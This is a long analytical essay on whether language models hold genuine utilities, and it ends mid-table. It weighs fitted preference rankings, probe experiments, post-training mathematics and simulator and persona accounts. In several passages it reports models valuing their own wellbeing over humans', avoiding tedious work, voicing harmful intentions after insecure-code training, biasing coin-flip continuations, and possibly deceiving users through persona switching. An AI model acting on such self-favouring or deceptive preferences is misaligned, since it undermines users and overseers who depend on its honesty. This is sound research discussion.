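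The team also asked free-form questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire at a particular museum. They fitted a utility to saving each painting and checked whether the model named the one with the highest utility. The largest models did so more than 60% of the time, compared with 36.6% for Llama 3.1 (8B). This is good evidence that the ranking isn't a product of the "A" or "B" format. It's weaker evidence about how models act, because no painting was in danger and the model was in effect answering the same question in another form. Mazeika responded to this objection online by saying that what a language model says is effectively what it does. Later experiments test that claim directly by looking at what models do when nobody asks about their preferences.

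### What independent noise can't produce

The best evidence in the argument is that the fit predicts held-out pairs. If the researchers leave out every comparison between the kayak and the horse, the fit still predicts the answer from how each fared against mugs, asteroids and everything else. The model has no memory of those other conversations, and the sampler draws fresh random numbers in each, so if the answers were only noise, they would be unrelated. On 500 held-out pairs, guessing would score 50% on average, with a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, so a score of 92% would be almost 19 standard errors above chance.

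Independent noise can't create an ordering of outcomes, although it can obscure one, so the ordering must come from something that stays the same from one conversation to the next. The candidates are the network's weights and the fixed part of the prompt.

This also answers a common complaint, repeated in *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026), that fitting a utility function shows little because one can always be fitted to a set of choices. That may be true of choices already in the data, but predicting new ones is harder, and the coin-tosser fails at it. It also matters little here whether there is exactly one ordering, since several stable orderings would still be stable structure. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports more intransitivity than noise around a single ranking can explain, in every combination of model and data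 set tested.

However, the structure can be much coarser than a table of 500 utilities suggests. A model could sort the outcomes into six equally large grades, from terrible to wonderful, and answer at random when two outcomes share a grade. Five out of six random pairs fall into different grades, and the model would always order these consistently with the grades. The fit would predict the rest correctly half the time, so its expected accuracy would be 5/6 + 1/12, or about 92%, the same as GPT-4o's. A cycle can occur only when three outcomes share a grade, which happens in one of 36 random triples, so about 1% of triples would produce a cycle. GPT-4o may well make finer distinctions than this, but its headline figures don't require them. The figures are much weaker evidence of a settled preference between a kayak and a horse than between a kayak and an asteroid.

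### The trend in newer models

Several teams have since tested newer models. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, studied 20 of them, from Llama 3.1 (8B) to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Many current models score near the top on MMLU, so the team used a broader capability index. Each model chose between two questions, mostly taken from Quora, and then had to answer the one it chose. More capable models had fewer preference cycles ($r = -0.67$) and stronger preferences ($r = 0.51$). Preferences between professional work tasks were also stronger in more capable models ($r = 0.55$).

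Part of this trend comes from the order of the options. Weak models often strongly favour the first or second option, which produces cycles. When Wang and colleagues excluded models with this bias, the correlation for cycles weakened to −0.60 on the Quora questions. On the work tasks it was −0.25, which is indistinguishable from zero with 13 models. Wang and colleagues prefer the unfiltered results because a model with cyclical choices is incoherent whatever the cause. That's fair if the aim is to describe behaviour, but a model can stop favouring option A without acquiring any values.

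The same problem affects the original trend. A model that always answers "A" gets a "confidence" of 50% once the researchers pool both orders, so confidence rises as models lose this habit. MMLU also uses lettered answers, so a model that handles lettered questions badly will score poorly on it and look indifferent between outcomes, even if it could rank them well in another format.

Ajayi and colleagues found that coherence did not rise steadily with model size. They took 100 outcomes from the original study and wrote weaker and stronger versions of each to form a series. The kayak, for example, could come in seven grades from leaky to superb. They compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives. A coherent model should choose a better version at least as often as a worse one. On average, models met this standard in 59.5% of the series. The results for the GPT-5.4 family were as follows.

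| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Llama 3.1 (8B), a much weaker model, scored 60.0% without reasoning. When Ajayi and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 directly which version was better, it chose the better one 99% of the time, so the failures weren't due to confusion about that. Sampling noise is also an unlikely cause, since they ran the models at a temperature of 0.

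But the test fails a series of seven frequencies for one small dip and passes a completely flat series, so a model that ignores the differences between versions would get a perfect score. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 80.1% with reasoning, and its average choice frequencies were notably flat. At the low end, a version of GLM-4.5 that had only been pre-trained scored 10.1%, although its choices followed the grades closely apart from small reversals. These results cast doubt on the idea that coherence simply grows with size, but they don't disprove it.

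Newer models now differ little in their accuracy on held-out pairs. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the Thurstonian fits on seven newer models and four topics, such as countries and policies. Accuracy averaged 94.4%, with the small Qwen3.5-9B at 93.6% and the best model at 95.6%. The topics were narrower than the original 500 outcomes, so these figures aren't directly comparable with GPT-4o's 92%, but they leave little room for improvement.

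Coherent values may come from post-training rather than size. All the models in the original study were chat models that had undergone some form of post-training. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) describes an experiment by Berg and Kaiser on OLMo-2-32B, whose developers published its intermediate stages. After pre-training, the model's choices hardly depended on whether an option had a hidden positive or negative value. That dependence appeared during a stage of post-training that teaches a model to favour better replies over worse ones, although the network had represented the difference since pre-training. The number of parameters stayed the same throughout. If more capable models have also had more or better post-training, a correlation between capability and coherence can't separate the effect of size from that of post-training.

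### Sharper probabilities and firmer preferences

Mazeika and colleagues interpret growing decisiveness as a sign that preferences are becoming more complete. But suppose a larger model ranks all the outcomes exactly as a smaller one does, and every gap between logits is twice as large. This has the same effect on one-letter answers as halving the temperature. A pair that splits 60/40 in the smaller model splits 69/31 in the larger one, and the average "confidence" goes up.

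With 20 replies per pair and no order effect, the less likely option wins the majority about 13% of the time at a 60/40 split, but only about 2% of the time at 69/31. The larger model's recorded choices would therefore also form fewer cycles, and the fitted utilities would predict held-out choices more accurately. Three of the paper's indicators would improve together without any change in the model's ranking of the options.

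Researchers can check for this by reading the logits, which show the favoured option without sampling error. When Buchanan and Foster did this for portfolios, even the smaller models' rankings were close to transitive. This suggests that small models can have more orderly preferences than their sampled answers show, but it doesn't settle what happened in the original study, because choosing portfolios is simpler than ranking 500 miscellaneous outcomes.

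The firmness of a preference ought to show in what it takes to change the model's choice. Doubling all of a model's logit gaps doesn't change which trades it would accept. If it was indifferent between a kayak and $500, it still is. So a larger logit gap is not in itself a firmer preference, even though the gap is a property of the network. To show that preferences become firmer with scale, a study would have to show that it takes a larger offer to make larger models give up what they prefer, or that their choices change less when the question is reworded.

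### An argument about city sizes

Even if every trend is real, an orderly ranking is not enough to show that a model has values. Suppose researchers ask a model thousands of times which of two cities has more inhabitants. The answers will fit a single scale. More capable models will answer more decisively and with fewer cycles because they have learned more populations. A statistical tool could probably recover a city's size from activity inside the network. Asked for the largest city in Italy, the model will answer "Rome", which is also at the top of the fitted scale for Italian cities. All four premises hold, but nobody would conclude that the model wants cities to be large.

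Real judgement tasks show the same regularity. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), a model compared 80 political texts in every possible pair. Of the 82,160 possible triples, only 639 (0.8%) were circular. The order of the two texts hardly ever changed a clear judgement but often changed a close one, a pattern Mazeika and colleagues interpret as indifference. One would therefore expect any competent judge with a stable criterion to produce few cycles and to show order effects on close calls.

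Mazeika and colleagues could reply that they ask the model what it would prefer, and that the choice between kayaks and horses has no correct answer to look up. That difference is real, but a model could still choose by estimating how good most people would find each outcome. Its utilities would then be an accurate report of human values.

The convergence between models fits this interpretation well. Judges of the same thing should agree more as they improve, while agents with values of their own could disagree more. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping pre-training data causes the convergence. They add that utilities are more than a data bias, because they have a structure that a model can use to maximise something. But this only shows how such a ranking could be used, and an agent built to seek out large cities could use the ranking of cities in the same way.

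Some findings are harder to explain as reports of common opinion. GPT-4o's fitted utilities ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, which few people would endorse. However, the critic who reran the experiments found that GPT-4o-mini valued extra years of healthy life much more for "you" than for "you" described as an AI assistant, so the model may have taken "you" to mean a person. Wang and colleagues found that models tend to choose the shorter version of a task more often when the task is tedious than when it is creative, and that this difference grows with capability. Developers train models to do tedious work, and there is no obvious public consensus that the models could be reporting. This evidence supports the ambitious reading better than any measure of coherence does, because it concerns the content of the preferences.

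### What probes find inside the network

The third premise is meant to show that the utilities are more than a pattern in the answers. As a model reads the description of an outcome, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Mazeika and colleagues trained probes to turn the activations for a single outcome into a mean and a variance, then used these to predict the model's choices. The accuracy was close to chance for Llama 3.2 (1B) but approached that of the ordinary Thurstonian fit for Llama 3.3 (70B).

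The larger network's activations contain enough information to predict its choices, even when it reads only one outcome at a time. This counts against the idea that the ranking arises only when the model compares two options. But a probe can succeed because the activations encode that an outcome involves an asteroid and mass death, and training the probe gives those features a low weight. Larger networks also have more features for a probe to use. And since the test concerned choices, it doesn't show that the network represents how unsettled each preference is. Interpreting the variance as doubt would require evidence of that.

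A successful probe also doesn't show that the network uses the information when it chooses. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that, for emotions, a probe's high accuracy establishes that the information is present, but not that changing it would change the output. Similarly, an outdoor thermometer can predict how many people will wear coats, even though heating the thermometer wouldn't change what they wear.

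Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, ran the missing experiment, using choices between tasks instead of states of the world. They trained probes on Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, and the probes' predictions correlated with the fitted utilities of new tasks at 0.87 and 0.94. The probes did better than similar ones trained on a separate network that encodes only the content of a text, so topic alone doesn't explain the result. Then, while Gemma read two tasks, they pushed the activations for one task along the probe's direction and those for the other task the opposite way. The probability of choosing the first task ranged from about 0.01 to about 0.99, depending on the direction and strength of the push. Random directions had no effect.

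So for one model and one kind of choice, something like a scale of how favourable each option is helps to produce the answer. This is a considerably stronger finding than the original probe result. But Gilg and colleagues also told the models to play other personas, including an evil one whose fitted utilities correlated slightly negatively with those of the ordinary assistant ($r = -0.15$). A probe trained only on the assistant still predicted the evil persona's preferences to some extent ($r = 0.24$), and pushing along the same direction controlled the choices of all six personas tested. The network seems to reuse one scale for whichever persona is active. They also looked for preferences that persist across all the personas and found no clear evidence of any.

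### Whose utilities the fit measures

Mazeika and colleagues' own experiments raise the same problem. To compare models with politicians, they had Llama 3.3 (70B) simulate more than 30 political figures and party averages by opening the prompt with a line such as "You are Joe Biden". They then fitted utilities to its choices between 150 policy proposals. The utilities of the simulated Bernie Sanders correlated at 0.98 with those of the simulated Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, his political ally, and at 0.13 with those of the simulated Donald Trump.

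A correlation of 0.98 is possible only if both sets of utilities are highly reliable, because independent errors in either would lower it. The simulated Sanders therefore has stable and orderly preferences over policies, by the standard that Mazeika and colleagues apply to the models themselves. Yet the weights are the same for Sanders and Trump, and only the name in the prompt differs. If coherence were enough for a value system, Llama would have more than 30 of them, some opposed. It seems more natural to say that the model can predict what various people would choose. So coherence doesn't show whether the answers without a name in the prompt express the model's values or those of one more character.

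Mazeika accepted in the online discussion that personas change the utilities, and said this was to be expected. He argued that the values are quite stable within the default persona, both across wordings and throughout long software engineering tasks. This is a reasonable defence of the measurements, because most users meet the default persona and its preferences matter in practice even if the network could simulate others. But it attributes the values to the assistant that the model normally presents rather than to the model itself.

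Mazeika conceded that the default persona doesn't have just one set of utilities either, since the exchange rates between groups of people come much closer to one when models reason first. He compared this to the difference between fast and slow thinking in people. He maintained that the models still have utilities in a meaningful sense, but that these depend on how much computation a model can use to consider an outcome. He also described the fitted numbers as utilities that explain a model's preferences well, not as "the" utilities of the model.

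The comparison with people is apt, but it is a reason not to treat quick answers as settled values. Someone who quickly says that one stranger's life is worth ten others, but decides on reflection that all the lives are worth about the same, would normally want others to go by the second answer. The published exchange rates came from single-letter replies, which are more like the first answer.

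## Forecasts about a character or preferences of a model

A language model that can reproduce the preferences of opposed politicians may still be reproducing someone's preferences when the prompt doesn't mention a person. Knowing what the model's probabilities represent helps identify whose preferences they are, and what the probabilities represent differs between the two stages of training.

### What pre-training rewards

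Pre-training teaches a network to predict text, not to choose between a kayak and a horse. Its penalty is lowest when its probabilities match the frequencies in the text. If a base model (one that is pre-trained but not post-trained) gives "kayak" a probability of 0.70, that number is most naturally read as a forecast that about 70% of texts that begin like the prompt continue with "kayak".

Suppose the text is a questionnaire that doesn't identify the person filling it in. Perhaps 70% of the likely writers want the kayak and 30% want the horse, and none of them hesitates. Or perhaps every likely writer is torn and picks the kayak 70% of the time. If $c$ stands for the writer, both cases fit the same sum:

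$$P(\text{kayak}) = \sum_c P(c \mid \text{text})\,P(\text{kayak} \mid c)$$

The penalty for this one token depends only on the total, so it doesn't favour either case. But a network that keeps track of the writer predicts later tokens better, because someone who has just chosen the kayak is more likely to write about rivers next.

In both cases, the spread describes what the text leaves open about its author. In the 2022 essay *Simulators*, the writer known as janus argues that training on prediction rewards spread-out probabilities when information is missing, whereas an agent that maximises utility isn't supposed to act more randomly because it is unsure. If Ruth is 70% sure about the kayak, she should still pick it every time, but a good forecaster with the same evidence should say 0.70.

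### What post-training adds

Post-training changes what the numbers mean. In a common method, people compare pairs of replies, a second network learns to score replies as those people would, and developers adjust the language model to earn high scores. They also penalise it for drifting too far from the earlier model. For a given prompt, the goal is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \parallel \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

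Here $\pi(y)$ is the new model's probability of the reply $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the earlier model's, and $r(y)$ is the reward. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of $\ln(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$ over the new model's replies, and it is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how large the penalty is for a given divergence from the earlier model.

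*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best possible $\pi$ by setting the derivative for each reply to zero, with a multiplier $\lambda$ that keeps the probabilities adding up to one:

$$r(y) - \beta\left(\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

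For two replies, the new log-odds are therefore the old log-odds plus the difference in reward divided by $\beta$:

$$\ln\frac{\pi(\text{kayak})}{\pi(\text{horse})} = \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{kayak})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{horse})} + \frac{r(\text{kayak}) - r(\text{horse})}{\beta}$$

A split of 70/30 has log-odds of about 0.85. With $\beta$ at 0.1, very different histories lead to it.

| Earlier model's probability of the kayak | Reward for the kayak minus reward for the horse | What training did |
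|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.085 | Created the whole leaning |
| 0.70 | 0 | Left the old forecast alone |
| 0.30 | 0.169 | Reversed the old forecast |
| 0.90 | −0.135 | Weakened the old forecast |

All four models answer 70/30, so a researcher can't determine from the answers alone which history produced them. In the second row, the number is still a forecast about writers. In the first, it comes entirely from the scores and does not reflect any difference between writers.

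The kayak's probability also depends heavily on $\beta$. If the earlier model is evenly split and the reward difference is 0.085, the probability is 0.60 at a $\beta$ of 0.2, 0.85 at 0.05 and 0.9998 at 0.01. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning researchers know this formula as the softmax policy, and when the earlier model is uniform, $\beta$ takes exactly the place of temperature. So there are two temperatures, one that users can adjust and one that the developer sets during training, whose effect stays in the weights.

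The reward difference isn't a direct measure of what people want either. If the scoring network follows the Bradley-Terry formula, with rewards as strengths, a difference of 0.085 means raters favour the kayak in about 52% of comparisons. At a $\beta$ of 0.1, this 52/48 split among raters becomes a 70/30 split in the model. Raters may also favour an answer because it sounds familiar. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that they tend to prefer replies to which base models assign higher probability, even when the replies are equally correct, so a perfect estimate of their preferences would preserve this bias.

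Real training departs a long way from the formula. Nobody computes the exact optimum, since that would mean listing every possible reply. Developers instead approximate it with algorithms such as PPO, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains. Some training also uses no penalty, and *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the objective then makes no reference to the base model. If the kayak and the horse earn the same reward in that case, every split between them scores equally well, so the objective does nothing to preserve the old 70/30 split. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the pressure towards a single answer to maximising expected reward, and the penalty only counteracts that pressure.

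According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, the distortion can produce too much variety instead of too little, depending on the model and the data, so a researcher can't apply one standard correction. Raters have also probably never compared a kayak with a horse, so the model's answer depends on how training on other replies happened to generalise, which the formula doesn't cover.

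For these reasons, a 70/30 split in a chat model's answers is a poor forecast of how people would answer, even when someone asks the model for a forecast. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) finds that chat models can state how answers should be distributed and still fail to reproduce that distribution when they answer one call at a time. The split mixes an old forecast with a learned leaning, and nobody can tell from the answers how much each contributes.

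### A simulator and its characters

The simulator view starts from pre-training. *Simulators* compares a network trained on prediction to the laws of physics, and the characters in its text to the things those laws govern. Janus calls the network a simulator and its characters simulacra. The same network can write both a smuggler and the border guard who wants to stop him, so in that sense neither character's goal is the network's own.

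Janus generalizes this as the "prediction orthogonality thesis", which holds that a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any goals and any degree of skill, up to the limit of the model's own ability. Better prediction therefore makes the model better at portraying agents, including confused and inconsistent ones, without necessarily making the model itself more of an agent.

Janus sees no need to treat the network as an agent whose single goal is to play roles well. An agent that valued accurate prediction should try to make its text easier to predict and should resist being switched off. Pre-training gives no incentive for either, because the network's own output is never fed back to it as an action with consequences. The argument is good for base models, but it weakens once developers reward a model for replies it has generated itself, as they do in much of post-training.

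Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) give a more cautious version in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, also concentrating on base models. They recommend talking about a chatbot's beliefs and wishes as one talks about an actor's part. But an actor studies one role in advance, whereas a language model starts with a distribution of characters that fit the conversation and narrows it as the text grows, so they consider improvised theatre a closer comparison. They write that the simulator itself has no beliefs, preferences or goals, "not even simulated versions".

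This conflicts with the conclusion Mazeika and colleagues draw from their fits, that "genuine internal utilities" emerge in language models. Both sides can accept that the answers are orderly, but they disagree about whether the order belongs to the network or to a character it is playing.

### An object that nobody chose

Shanahan and colleagues illustrate their view with the game of twenty questions. A player tells the model to think of an object without naming it, then asks yes/no questions. A person would pick an object and stick to it, but they argue that the model produces answers that fit its earlier ones without ever picking an object. Each answer rules out some objects.

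Suppose the answers have established that the object is large, wooden and musical. The player gives up and asks what it was, and the model says a piano. The player then regenerates the reply, as many chat interfaces allow, and this time the model says a harp. Both objects fit the earlier answers. If the model had settled on the piano at the start and kept it, the second reply couldn't have been a harp.

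*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) presents a proof and an experiment based on this example. The proof applies to any model whose replies depend only on the visible conversation. Two games can have identical transcripts but different secrets, a piano in one and a harp in the other. If the player then asks whether the object has a keyboard, the right answer differs between the games. But the model receives the same input in both, so it answers "yes" with the same probability and can't be reliably right in both.

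Baldelli and colleagues played Hangman up to a chosen point and then copied the conversation several times. In one copy they asked the model to reveal its word. In each of the others they asked whether the word was a particular candidate that fit the letters shown so far. A consistent host would confirm the revealed word and deny the rest. Ordinary chat models failed this test regardless of size. They also failed a version for medical students, in which the model plays a patient with a hidden illness. Reasoning models have the same problem in ordinary chat interfaces, which discard the hidden reasoning after each turn.

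Private notes that carry over between turns can prevent this failure. Shanahan and colleagues mention in a footnote that a model could write the object down in a hidden monologue, and Baldelli and colleagues restored consistency by giving models such notes. Without them, the problem persists in current products. *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (2026) describes assistants that host number-guessing games in which the secret number never existed, but its own measurement covers only five games.

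The example is strong evidence that the model hadn't chosen an object before the reveal, but the model could still have stable leanings. If a researcher regenerates the reveal a thousand times, the model might name the piano in 60% of cases, the harp in 30% and the cello in 10%, and produce the same distribution the next day. A fixed answer wouldn't prove that the model had chosen in advance either, because at a temperature of 0 it might name the piano every time by working out the answer afresh from the transcript.

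The proof relies on two games that have the same transcript but different secrets. A model whose weights made it choose the piano in every game would pass the test without any memory. Unlike the secret object, which is supposed to change between games, a preference isn't supposed to change from one conversation to the next. So a model could prefer kayaks in every fresh conversation without storing that preference anywhere except in its weights.

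Shanahan and colleagues compare the secret object to the character itself. On their account, the prompt leaves several characters possible, and an answer narrows them down instead of reporting what one of them already thought. This does carry over as a warning that the seven kayaks and three horses may not come from one character who had a view about kayaks before the question and expressed it imperfectly.

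### The Assistant as a selected persona

Most people use chat models, whose developers have worked to make one character dominate. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describe how this could fit the simulator view. In their account, a network learns to simulate many personas in pre-training, and post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, a user of Claude is talking to something like a character in a story that the network generates.

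The optimum formula suggests how selection might work, because it has the same form as Bayes' theorem, with the earlier model as the prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ in the role of the evidence. Each rewarded reply then counts as evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is. Marks and colleagues call this idea "fine-tuning = conditioning", but consider it somewhat too strong, partly because some features inside chat models don't exist in the base models.

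Their best evidence comes from training that has oddly broad effects. When researchers trained models to write insecure code, the models also began to say they wanted to harm people, although the training data contained only code. This makes sense if the network is inferring a character, because someone who secretly plants security holes is probably malicious in other ways. The same account explains why the effect goes away when the user's training prompt explicitly asks for insecure code, since supplying it is then a sign of obedience.

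Other evidence is more anecdotal. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another Claude model, running a vending machine business, told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person and was wearing a navy blazer. Probably nobody rewarded such claims during training. They look like leftovers from the human characters in the training text, which may also explain why a model without a body leans toward either a kayak or a horse.

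Marks and colleagues leave open whether a model has any goals outside the Assistant. At one extreme, the network is a "shoggoth" that plays the Assistant for purposes of its own. At the other, it is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no purposes. In between, a simple mechanism might switch between personas in a way that serves a goal none of them has. For example, a model rewarded in training for denying any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics might learn to portray a liar, or it might switch to a character whose knowledge stops in 2020. In the second case, the system as a whole deceives the user even though each character is honest.

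In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a message in which a user promised to flip a coin and then set one of two tasks. Heads meant a harmless question about dice, and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The message broke off just before the result, and the model continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 such prompts, it consistently favoured the result that led to the task the Assistant prefers. Its base model mostly gave each result about 50%.

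The user was speaking here, and a coin has no preferences, so a pure forecaster should have stayed near 50/50. The departure from 50/50 counts against the idea that a chat model is only a predictor with an Assistant inside it. It doesn't establish that there is a shoggoth, because the Assistant's preferences might affect everything the network writes, or the network might have learned to tell stories in which things go the Assistant's way. But it shows that a choice probability can reflect a preference even when nobody has asked for one.

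### Where the Assistant sits among other characters

If the Assistant is one persona among many, we should be able to find it among the others inside the network. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, tried this with Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They told each model to play 275 roles, from "reviewer" to "ghost" and "leviathan", and asked it 240 questions in each role. They discarded replies in which the model hadn't taken on the role, then averaged the network's activations for each role and for the model's ordinary replies.

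Lu and colleagues then looked for the direction along which the roles differed most. In all three models, it ran from fantastical characters at one end to evaluators and consultants at the other, and the roles fell in nearly the same places from model to model (correlations above 0.92). The ordinary Assistant was almost at the professional end of this direction and somewhere in the middle of the other main directions. They define the Assistant Axis as the difference between the Assistant's average activations and those of the other roles, which is close to this direction.

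The axis seems to exist before post-training creates the Assistant. When Lu and colleagues steered two base models along it, the models completed sentences such as "My job is to" with more therapists and consultants and fewer religious callings. This fits the claim that post-training selects a character from material already in the base model.

Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to the Assistant. Pushing the chat models away from the Assistant end made them more likely to claim a human name and a birthplace. In long conversations with other models playing users, they stayed near the Assistant end when the subject was coding or writing, but drifted away when a user was in emotional distress or pressed them about their own nature. Models that had drifted were more likely to give harmful replies. Keeping activations from falling below a typical Assistant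 level cut harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts that impose a dangerous persona, with no loss on tests of ability.

### Three places for the variation

If a chat model picks the kayak 70% of the time, the other 30% could now have its source in three different places.

A 70/30 split in a model's sampled answers could reflect doubt about which persona is speaking. The prompt might leave a 70% chance of a character who loves rivers and a 30% chance of one who grew up with horses, each with a settled preference. If so, a prompt that establishes the persona should remove the split, moving the probability of the river answer towards 1 for the river lover and towards 0 for the rider.

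The variation could reflect the persona's own uncertainty, with the Assistant, or whichever character is speaking, really torn between the two options. If so, fixing the persona more firmly should leave the figure near 0.70. The figure should change when the prompt gives the character something relevant to consider, such as a bad back or a dry summer, much as an afternoon on the river would change Ruth's preference.

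It could also be noise that belongs to neither. The model may be more likely to output "A" whoever is speaking, and a penalty in training may have kept some probability on the horse although the raters clearly preferred the kayak. Marks and colleagues describe a fault of this kind in Claude Haiku 4.5. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, the model reasoned that it does, answered "No", and then corrected itself. They suspect that a habit of answering "no" to simple yes/no questions about arithmetic interferes with the portrayal of a competent assistant. Holding the persona fixed or giving relevant reasons should have little effect on such noise, but swapping the options or changing the temperature should alter it.

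Only the second case could count as preference uncertainty. In the first, none of the possible speakers is unsure about kayaks, and the uncertainty is about which of them is speaking.

The test is hard to run because a description detailed enough to fix a persona usually also gives it reasons for its choice. For example, "she grew up by a river" both identifies a character and settles her choice. Naming the Assistant also leaves some of its traits open, since post-training specifies a good deal about how it should treat users and probably nothing about its taste in boats. One can then describe the same 0.70 as doubt about which version of the Assistant is speaking or as an Assistant without a settled view. There is a fact about which description is right for Ruth, but there may not be one for a character whose author never thought about horses.

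Researchers have found that a model's preferences depend heavily on its persona. Gilg and colleagues found that a sentence such as "you adore cheese" changed both the model's choices and their probe's reading, and that the two changes were closely correlated ($r$ of about 0.95). The probe rated harmless tasks 4.52 points higher than harmful ones on average when Gemma played the ordinary Assistant, but rated harmful tasks 1.15 points higher when it played an evil persona. So the internal scale that the probe reads represents what is good from the active character's point of view. This may not hold for every model. In the larger Qwen model, a probe trained on the ordinary Assistant was useless for a version fine-tuned into a sadist, and pushing along the probe's direction didn't control choices as it had in Gemma.

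### Whether the Assistant's values are enough

The strongest reply to all this accepts that the network is a simulator and the Assistant is a character. Users still talk to the Assistant, and companies still let it write code and send email, so its preferences, if stable, are the ones that shape what happens. Whether something else lies underneath makes no difference to the person who receives the email. Shanahan and colleagues concede much of this. They write that once role play has real effects through tools, the difference between acting for oneself and merely playing someone who does starts to look "a little moot".

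Some philosophers hold that the characters language models play are real enough to have minds. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) defends this view against the claim that the characters are illusions. If this view is right, calling the Assistant a character is no reason to deny that it has values.

The reply still leaves open how many choosers there are. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) describes two proposals by Beckmann and Butlin about what the owner of such a mind would be: one persona in one stretch of a single conversation, or the same persona across every conversation with the same model. On the second proposal, ten fresh conversations give ten answers from one chooser, as talk of a model's uncertainty requires. On the first, each answer comes from a different chooser, so no chooser's answer has varied. These ten choosers don't disagree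 the way kayak lovers and horse lovers do, because they are exact copies until a random number leads them to different answers. Beckmann and Butlin consider the evidence preliminary and leave the question open.

The reply also depends on the Assistant being stable, which a critic of the original study (not the one who reran its experiments) doubted in the same online discussion. The critic argued that the fitted utilities show what a model answers when its context contains only the question, not what it would prefer after ten thousand tokens of discussion with a thoughtful user or under a system prompt instructing it to pursue that user's goals. Some models were known for quickly adopting whatever opinions the user seemed to hold. Without other information, a model might just be predicting what a typical person in its training data would prefer.

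Mazeika and colleagues answered part of this by reporting that the utilities stayed stable throughout long software engineering tasks, which is evidence that a long context alone doesn't erase the preferences. On the point about agreeable models, they conceded that models may well adjust their values within a conversation.

The finding looks weaker given the Assistant Axis results. Coding was one of the subjects on which Lu and colleagues' models stayed in character, so software records are among the easiest places to find a stable Assistant. A harder test would be to fit utilities after a long conversation with a distressed user, or after one about the model's own nature.

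Even that test could miss a change. Lu and colleagues found that the latest user message predicted a model's position on the axis well, explaining between 53% and 77% of the variation, and that short, well-defined requests kept models near the Assistant end. A question that asks only for "A" or "B" is about as well-defined as a request can be. It might move the model back toward the Assistant end only during the measurement, while the character who had been talking to the user a moment earlier would have chosen differently.

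## Telling one noisy ordering from a mixture of several

If a model's answers come from several characters, the answers may follow several rankings of the same outcomes. A single fitted utility function would then average these into a ranking that none of the characters holds. A mixture of rankings is already a random utility model, so the two are not competing explanations.

### Random utility as a distribution over orderings

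If we draw values for all 500 outcomes at once in the Thurstonian model, instead of for two at a time, sorting them gives a complete ranking. The next set of draws gives a somewhat different one. The chance that the kayak beats the horse is the total probability of the rankings that put the kayak higher. In *Moderate Utility*, He and Natenzon (2023) define a random utility model as any probability distribution over strict orderings.

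Several personas, each with a fixed ranking and some probability of producing the response, also form such a distribution. Cai and Zheng likewise group users with fixed rankings and users who choose noisily into one class of random utility preferences.

The two cases differ in how the sampled rankings vary. With one ordering and independent noise, the rankings scatter around a central ranking, and the kayak's position in one sample doesn't help predict the canoe's. With several orderings, switching from a river lover's ordering to a rider's moves kayaks, canoes and wetsuits down together.

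Several orderings can also produce a pattern that one noisy ordering can't. Suppose a model uses each of these rankings a third of the time:

- kayak, horse, mug
- horse, mug, kayak
- mug, kayak, horse

The kayak is above the horse in the first and third rankings, the horse is above the mug in the first and second, and the mug is above the kayak in the second and third. Each of these preferences therefore has probability 2/3, and together they form a cycle. This is Condorcet's voting paradox, with rankings in place of voters. No Thurstonian model can reproduce the cycle, because the option with the higher mean wins more than half the time, whatever the variances.

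Any one ordering can match at most two of the three steps in a cycle, so the three probabilities in a mixture of orderings can't add up to more than 2. The example reaches that limit. If each probability were 0.7, the total would be 2.1, which no mixture could produce.

A mixture of only two orderings never produces a majority cycle. If one ordering has a weight of 0.7 and the other 0.3, the majority preference matches the heavier ordering on every pair. The low cycle rates in large models therefore don't rule out a mixture.

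### How much transitivity each account requires

Suppose a model picks the kayak over the horse with probability 0.8 and the horse over the mug with probability 0.6. The accounts allow different probabilities for picking the kayak over the mug.

| Source of the answers | Probability of the kayak over the mug |
|---|---|
| One ordering, with the same amount of noise for every outcome | At least 0.8 |
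| Thurstonian model with a separate variance for each outcome | More than 0.6 |
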